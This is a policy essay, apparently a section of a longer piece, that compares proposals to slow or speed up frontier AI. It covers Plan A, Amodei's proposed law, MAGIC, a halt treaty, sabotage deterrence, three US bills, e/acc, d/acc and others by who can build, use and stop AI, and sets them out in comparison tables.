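Even Plan A's authors put the chance that governments will adopt something like it at only 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman cites the estimate in *AI 2040* that the agreement would have roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs.

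Alexander replies that real political change happens in crises, when governments adopt whatever plausible plan is ready. He also thinks China might agree because it is behind and the deal would guarantee a tie. An American president might refuse for the same reason. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

Once the agreement was in force, both sides would have reason to keep it, since breaking it would mean losing their new data centers. Each government could hold kill switches for the other's data centers. Or the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's buildings without killing anyone.

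This threat becomes more extreme the longer the agreement lasts. If the world's computing power grew a hundredfold, 99 percent of it would be at risk, and by then most people would depend on what it produced. A government might reasonably doubt that its rival would carry out the threat, since the rival would know that its own data centers would be next.

### Amodei's plan for companies and Congress

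Dario Amodei's two essays would leave much more of the present industry in place. In September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three parts:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made this difficult.
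- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify it.

Amodei had already asked Congress for more than evaluators in June, when he called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

In November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz reported that Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

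The effect of a wait depends on how quickly developers produce new generations of models. The table shows the largest possible reduction in pace, which would occur only if developers made no progress toward the next model while they waited. In practice they would keep working with older models, so the reduction would be smaller.

| Time between generations without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
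|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

The rule therefore slows a fast takeoff much more than it slows gradual progress. It resembles the AI Futures Project's proposal to allow only models at least nine months old in AI research, but its delay is shorter. If a company could sell its new model during the delay, customers would also get it before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one.

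Companies would still build frontier AI under this law, and the federal government would gain clearer power to stop them. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. That would give more authorities the power to stop AI and would probably slow progress, since a developer might have to satisfy the strictest of them.

Amodei and Plan A differ most on China. Plan A guarantees that the United States and China stay level in AI, whereas Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips and prevent authoritarian states from building advanced AI first. His plan would leave most of the power to build frontier AI with companies in democratic countries.

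In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers and that would have done less. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might even have made keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today. The November essay is more ambitious, but only a finished bill would show who could block a training run, what evidence they would need and what right of appeal there would be.

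Anthropic has slowed a little on its own. The training delay that Amodei disclosed in November lasted at least six weeks, which the company used mainly to better protect its model weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### One developer for the world

Under Amodei's proposal, several companies would still compete to build frontier AI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023 that only MAGIC, a multinational consortium, be allowed to build it. Companies could still build less advanced systems. MAGIC's member governments would decide who benefited from its work, so the consortium would have nearly all the power to build frontier AI, decide who may use it and halt its development.

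MAGIC would stop everyone else from developing advanced AI, but the proposal doesn't set how fast MAGIC itself would advance. Like any pooled project, it could be slower than the companies it replaced because it would have no rivals, or faster because it would have more chips and researchers.

The international project that Forethought proposes is ambiguous about pace in the same way, since its main purpose is to prevent a dictatorship. The project is modeled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American member, Comsat, started with 61 percent of the votes under temporary rules. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, limited any member to 40 percent.

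So countries can start a project quickly under American leadership and share power more evenly later. But the United States needed other countries to make a satellite network useful. A project with superintelligence might not need anyone else, in which case nobody could force it to share power. Its members would have to agree before it succeeded on who would control it, and they would have less time to do so if AI advances quickly.

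### A halt by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would stop everyone, including governments, from building more advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10²². People could keep using existing AI systems.

Members would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it in a monitored facility. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so an unregistered group just under the limit could break the training rule only very slowly. But inspectors would have to look for machines worth perhaps half a million dollars, as well as data centers that use as much electricity as a city.

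The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. The ban would prevent the algorithmic improvements that threaten Plan A, but it would require policing what researchers may work on. Members could also act against countries that never signed.

The institute accepts that its proposed treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but thinks the present course creates more. The treaty would equalize the power to build frontier AI by denying it to everyone, but it would concentrate the power to stop AI in the coalition. Companies that already have good models could keep selling them without worrying that a competitor would release a better one.

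### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Countries might also slow each other down without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival become dominant, and that fear of sabotage would discourage reckless projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

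A government would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, it could attack power plants or bomb data centers. The proposal calls for governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centers far from cities.

The threat of sabotage would matter when a government had reason to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would lose 100 if its rival became dominant and 10 if it used sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. If sabotage always worked, the government would have reason to attack once it thought the chance of its rival becoming dominant was above 10 percent. If sabotage worked only half the time, that chance would have to be above 20 percent.

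Ordinary progress might never reach that point, while a sudden takeoff in one country could pass it quickly. Sabotage would therefore have little effect on the average pace and would mainly discourage attempts to race far ahead. This approach depends on each government judging the other's progress correctly, since one that overestimated its rival might start a war over a harmless project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also have governments track chips and protect model weights from terrorists. Their plan otherwise leaves companies free to build AI. Any country capable of sabotage could stop a project without the others' permission, though perhaps only a few have that capability.

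| Proposal | Who can build frontier AI | Who can use it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Licensed companies in several countries | Everyone | The US and Chinese governments |
| Amodei's law | Companies that meet the rules | Their customers | The federal government, and perhaps states |
| MAGIC | One international consortium | Whoever its members allow | The consortium and its members |
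| Halt treaty | Nobody | Everyone, but only existing systems | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Sabotage | Any developer that rivals tolerate | Their customers | Any country able to attack |

Of these designs, MAGIC centralizes control the most and sabotage the least. Plan A and the halt treaty give the same two governments the power to stop AI, but Plan A would allow many frontier developers and the treaty none. Knowing only that someone wants AI to slow down therefore doesn't tell you which proposal in the table they would support.

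### Three bills before Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had three serious proposals of their own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan as a cosponsor. The bill would base developers' duties on their size and set uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version lets stronger state laws stand, which gives more authorities a say. Her version sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on the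 pace of AI development would depend heavily on how often the regulator blocked a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Of the three bills, the MONITOR Act would give officials the most routine power over who can use frontier AI. But requiring approval at release wouldn't by itself stop a company from developing more capable models internally, like the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in. So the bill could concentrate control without slowing frontier development much.

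The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, deals with pace more directly. The government could limit how fast capabilities grow, and its evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties, which would give courts and injured people some power to restrain developers.

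Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, which is Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research becomes fully automated.

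## Proposals to speed AI up and the control they imply

People who want AI to advance quickly disagree about who should control it at least as much as people who want to slow it down do. Some want no central authority, while others want the US government to run the whole effort.

### Effective accelerationism

Two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, set out effective accelerationism (e/acc) in 2022. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argue from physics that the universe favors matter that captures more energy, and that this explains life, intelligence and markets. Their practical argument is that a population adapts faster when its members differ more, so many competing companies should find better uses for a technology than a planner could. The two also argue that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike, and that a planner works from crude models and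 incomplete information.

The notes present decentralization as valuable because it speeds up progress. They allow for hierarchies that keep adapting, and they don't rule out one company winning. Guillaume Verdon, whom Forbes identified in 2023 as the man behind the pseudonym Beff Jezos, has also presented distributed control as a goal. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) describes his chip startup, Extropic, as working to make AGI arrive quickly and remain "beyond the control of a single corporation or government."

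An unrestricted market probably would not deliver both. The notes rely on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result in biology that links the speed of adaptation to the variance in fitness. But selection also reduces that variance, because the fittest crowd out the rest. Suppose ten developers start out equal, and one triples in size every year while the others double. The leader's share rises from 10 percent to 46 percent after five years and 86 percent after ten. The market stays varied only if newcomers keep arriving or the leader's growth slows, and training runs that cost billions of dollars keep most newcomers out.

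Vitalik Buterin raised another problem in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Steady exponential growth preserves the ratio of power between a leader and a follower, but faster-than-exponential growth increases it. If capability doubles once a year, a developer three months ahead is 1.19 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every week and the rival learns nothing from the leader, the same lead makes the developer about 8,000 times as capable.

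In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) adds that when attack is easier than defense, somebody can offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. e/acc has no authority that could prevent this. In the title of its interview, Reason asks whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI," like the right to bear arms. A right to run AI on your own machine would protect your ability to use it, but it wouldn't give you the chips to build a frontier model.

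The five leading American developers have stayed fairly close together under light regulation, which is some evidence for e/acc. But AI has only recently begun to do much of its own research, so we can't infer from this whether they would stay close during a takeoff.

### A national project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He wanted the United States to build a healthy lead over China, partly so that it could use some of that time to work on safety. In Buterin's summary, the United States would gain a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to limit how many machines it runs. AI would therefore advance quickly until the United States had won, and the United States would choose the pace after that. Buterin thinks this could combine the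 dangers of a race with those of central control, and would rather limit everyone on equal terms.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 proposal would concentrate control of AI less than its comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. Its suggestions included multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies, so several companies could still build frontier AI, with the government as a major customer.

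*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines full centralization, in which the government brings AGI development under its direct control. The Defense Production Act might let the president direct where chips go and make companies accept contracts. If the government reserved enough computing power for its own project, it could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without nationalizing any company. Experts disagree about whether it could do this without Congress or the courts.

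Such a project wouldn't have to be fast. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause, and the project would abandon the race if it found that it couldn't build AGI safely. Warnings would also need to reach the top quickly. One model is CRITIC, an American intelligence system from 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

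With these features, a national project would be concentrated but fairly cautious. But a government that founded it to beat China might not want a board that often said no. Even without such a board, the project could be slower than the companies it replaced if bureaucracy slowed it more than pooled computing power sped it up.

US policy since 2024 has favored speed without creating a central AGI project. In January 2025, President Trump revoked an executive order that had required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. That November he signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, in which he compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But the program mainly gives scientists AI tools, data and computing power, and is not meant to build AGI before AI companies do. Instead, the government has mostly increased its power to delay or restrict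 those companies' models.

### Several speeds instead of one

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) argues that delaying technology does great harm but that AI deserves unusual care. It proposes d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) points out that this stance goes beyond a call to slow down or go faster.

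It replaces one speed with several. Suppose tools for attack improve by 30 percent a year and tools for defense by 20 percent:

- If everything speeds up by half, the rates become 45 and 30 percent, and attackers pull ahead faster.
- If everything slows by half, the rates become 15 and 10 percent, and attackers still pull ahead, though less quickly.
- If only defense speeds up by half, both improve by 30 percent and attackers stop pulling ahead.

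Buterin wants to speed up work on defenses against disease, cyberattacks, physical attacks and misinformation. He thinks this also spreads control, because free societies do best when people can defend themselves easily, and when defense is hard, people fight until the strongest party rules.

He illustrates this with an imagined pandemic in 2042. In an example with invented numbers, each infected person would normally infect three others. Better air filtering halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people then respond to warnings from pocket air testers and avoid passing the virus on, the number falls to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out without anyone needing the power to lock down a city.

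The filters and testers still need funding, and Buterin accepts that avoiding central points of control ruins many business models and that the leading projects in most of these fields are proprietary. He wants new ways to fund public goods, so how fast defensive technology advances may depend on how well they work.

### Slowing frontier AI under d/acc

One criticism of Buterin's 2023 essay that he found especially compelling is that there may not be time to build the defenses if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous technology.

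In reply, he first proposed legal liability, mainly for users but also for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. Owners of equipment that an AI hacks could also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability weren't enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Under the square root rule used earlier for mergers, a 90 percent cut would slow research to 32 percent of its previous pace, and a 99 percent cut would slow it to 10 percent. Two years of research would produce about seven and a half months of ordinary progress under the smaller cut and about two and a half months under the larger one.

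Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all of this hardware or none of it, so nobody could quietly exempt an army or a favored company. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

This power is very centralized, even though the philosophy behind it favors decentralization. Any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's large-scale AI by refusing to sign. If each had an independent 5 percent chance in a given year of refusing for a bad reason, the chance of an unjustified shutdown would be about 14 percent. Requiring only two signatures would reduce that to less than 1 percent, but would also make a justified pause harder to start. The power would still be harder to abuse than a licensing system because the bodies couldn't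 favor some developers over others.

Buterin regards the pause as temporary. He expects laptops to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier, so the pause is useful only if people build defenses during it.

a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* presents Buterin's 2026 debate with Verdon as a choice between pushing AI forward as fast as possible and accelerating more carefully. According to the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, Buterin considered AGI in eight years safer than AGI in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay was unacceptable, but questioned whether humanity could choose the eight-year path. Although the "acc" in d/acc stands for "acceleration", the version Buterin now describes would slow progress toward AGI.

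### Telling defense from offense

People often can't tell in advance whether a technology will help attackers or defenders. A program that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first. Scientists sometimes make viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for a pandemic, and Buterin himself mentions that such research might have caused Covid.

Some technologies are easy to classify as defensive. Air filters are no use for attacking a city, and a mathematical proof that a program is secure gives a hacker little help. A funder could support these without having to classify everything else. Frontier AI is much harder to classify, because the same model can be used to repair a flaw or exploit it.

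The timing of access can make a technology more useful for defense. If software makers get a flaw-finding model three months before everyone else, they can repair their products first. But somebody has to decide who gets early access, and that concentrates control over how the model is used.

The history of defense is also less reassuring for AI than it looks, because people dealt with smog and ozone depletion after living with them for years. If a superintelligent system did enough damage the first time, nobody could build a defense afterwards.

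### A fiercely competitive frontier

In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, calls for many more companies at the frontier. He argues that concentration leads to stagnation and regulatory capture, and that competition lets customers choose safer products. He suggests more access to government data, shared research on basic problems and public computing power.

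One of Frazier's main examples is Western Union, the American telegraph company. In 1883, an English customer could send twenty words for 25 cents, while an American paid 38 cents for ten, about three times as much per word. Frazier attributes this to a more competitive European market. But the British Post Office had taken over inland telegraphs in 1870, so the cheaper English service came from a public monopoly, and the comparison is better evidence against private monopolies than for competition.

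Public computing power would help researchers more than it would help anyone challenge the leading AI companies. Empire AI, a New York consortium that Frazier cites, has about $500 million in funding. If it spent all of that on H100s at $30,000 each, it could buy about 17,000, which would give it 3 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates SpaceXAI has.

Frazier's model for shared research is Sematech, a consortium that American chipmakers founded in 1987 with government support. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that it led members to cut their own research spending by about 9 percent, probably because they duplicated less work. AI companies might do the same, or they might spend the savings on getting ahead. So this proposal could help smaller companies catch up without speeding up the frontier.

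Frazier concedes that having more frontier labs may raise the risk of loss of control or theft of model weights. He accepts that risk because he thinks a concentrated industry is nearly certain to stagnate. This claim is too strong, given the estimate that Intel would have innovated slightly faster without competition from AMD.

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, also favors competition over consolidation. *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing, and the Future* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) covers his case for open source and the company's revenue, which had passed $100 million a year. Hugging Face hosts other developers' models, so it has a commercial interest in a large supply of them.

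### Many AIs of comparable power

Another group wants many AI systems of roughly equal power and cares less about how many companies there are. If no system could dominate the others, together they could contain a dangerous one, much as a society contains a criminal. Developers could also learn from mistakes, instead of having to make the first powerful system safe on the first attempt.

Spreading power in this way might slow the race by reducing the reward for winning, since a developer that finished a few months late would lose some customers but survive.

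It works only if leads stay small. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer with a three-month lead can complete at most one generation before its rival catches up. If AI could improve itself without a new training run, the leader might complete dozens in that time.

Fast growth could also change which AIs survive. Suppose two groups of AIs start at the same size, but one grows 5 percent more slowly because it uses some of its resources to help people. By the time its rivals have doubled 20 times, the helpful group has doubled 19 times and is half their size. Governments have 20 years to respond if the rivals double once a year, but only 20 months if they double once a month.

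Many AIs also don't guarantee many people in control. A company can run a million copies of a model that all follow its instructions.

Leicht expects political resistance to decentralizing proposals in general. Companies will want AI that works alone once human help only adds cost. In chess, for example, teams of people and programs beat programs alone for only a short time. Governments rarely give up control over a technology they know is important. Leicht suggests separating civilian AI from military AI, but admits this will be difficult if the same features make a system useful for both purposes.

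### Comparing the proposals

In the table, ≠ means that the implied position differs from the stated one. For example, Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as spreading the technology's power widely, which doesn't fit its effect on who can stop AI. A question mark means that the evidence doesn't settle the implied position. The last column gives the causal claim that the implied position depends on most.

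| Proposal | Stated pace | Stated control | Implied pace | Who can build | Who can use | Who can stop | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Slow | Spread widely | Slow ? | Licensed companies in several countries | Everyone | US and Chinese governments ≠ | Inspectors find nearly all chips, and neither government leaves the deal |
| Amodei's law | Slower | Spread through fair institutions | Slower, mostly near a takeoff ? | Companies that meet the rules | Their customers | Federal government, perhaps states | Older models can't make up for the waiting period |
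| MAGIC | Halt outside the consortium | One international body | Fast or slow inside it ? | One consortium | Whoever its members allow | The consortium and its members | A developer without rivals has less reason to hurry |
| Forethought's coalition project | None | Shared among democracies | Fast or slow ? | One project | Whoever its members allow | Its members ? | Members can still restrain the project once it has superintelligence |
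| Halt treaty | Halt | Nobody builds, a coalition enforces | Halt ? | Nobody | Everyone, existing systems only | A coalition led by the US and China | Inspectors can find small groups of chips and secret research |
| Sabotage | No reckless races | No dominant country | Slower only near a takeoff ? | Any developer that rivals tolerate | Their customers | Any country able to attack | Governments judge each other's progress correctly |
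| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's version | None | Federal and state regulators | Little change or slower ? | Companies that meet the rules | Their customers | Federal and state governments | The regulator blocks models often enough to matter |
| MONITOR Act | None | Federal approval of releases | Little change at the frontier ? | Companies | Customers, after approval | Federal government, at release | Companies keep developing models they can't release |
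| SAFE AI Act | Slower if the government sets limits | Federal government and courts | Slower ? | Companies that meet the rules | Their customers | Federal government, and courts through liability | The limits start before a takeoff |
| e/acc | Fast | No central authority | Fast ? | A few companies with enough chips ≠ ? | Customers, or anyone if weights are open | Nobody by design, but a dominant company or state might ≠ ? | The leader pulls away faster than newcomers arrive |
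| National project | Fast | US government | Faster or slower ? | One project, or several contractors ? | Whoever the government allows | The president, or a board with legal power | Pooling adds more speed than bureaucracy removes |
| d/acc | Fast for defense, slower for AGI if necessary | Spread widely | Fast defense, slower AGI ? | Companies with enough chips ≠ | Anyone, for open defensive tools | Courts, and three international bodies if the pause exists ≠ | Funders can recognize defensive technology, and it arrives in time |
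| Competitive frontier | Fast | Many companies | Little change or faster ? | Perhaps a few more companies ≠ ? | Customers, with more choice | Mostly courts and customers | Public data and computing power are enough to reach the frontier |
| Many comparable AIs | None | Many AIs of similar power | Slower, with less to win ? | Many developers, if leads stay small ? | Many people, or a few owners of many AIs ? | Other AIs and their owners ? | No AI improves itself much faster than its rivals catch up |
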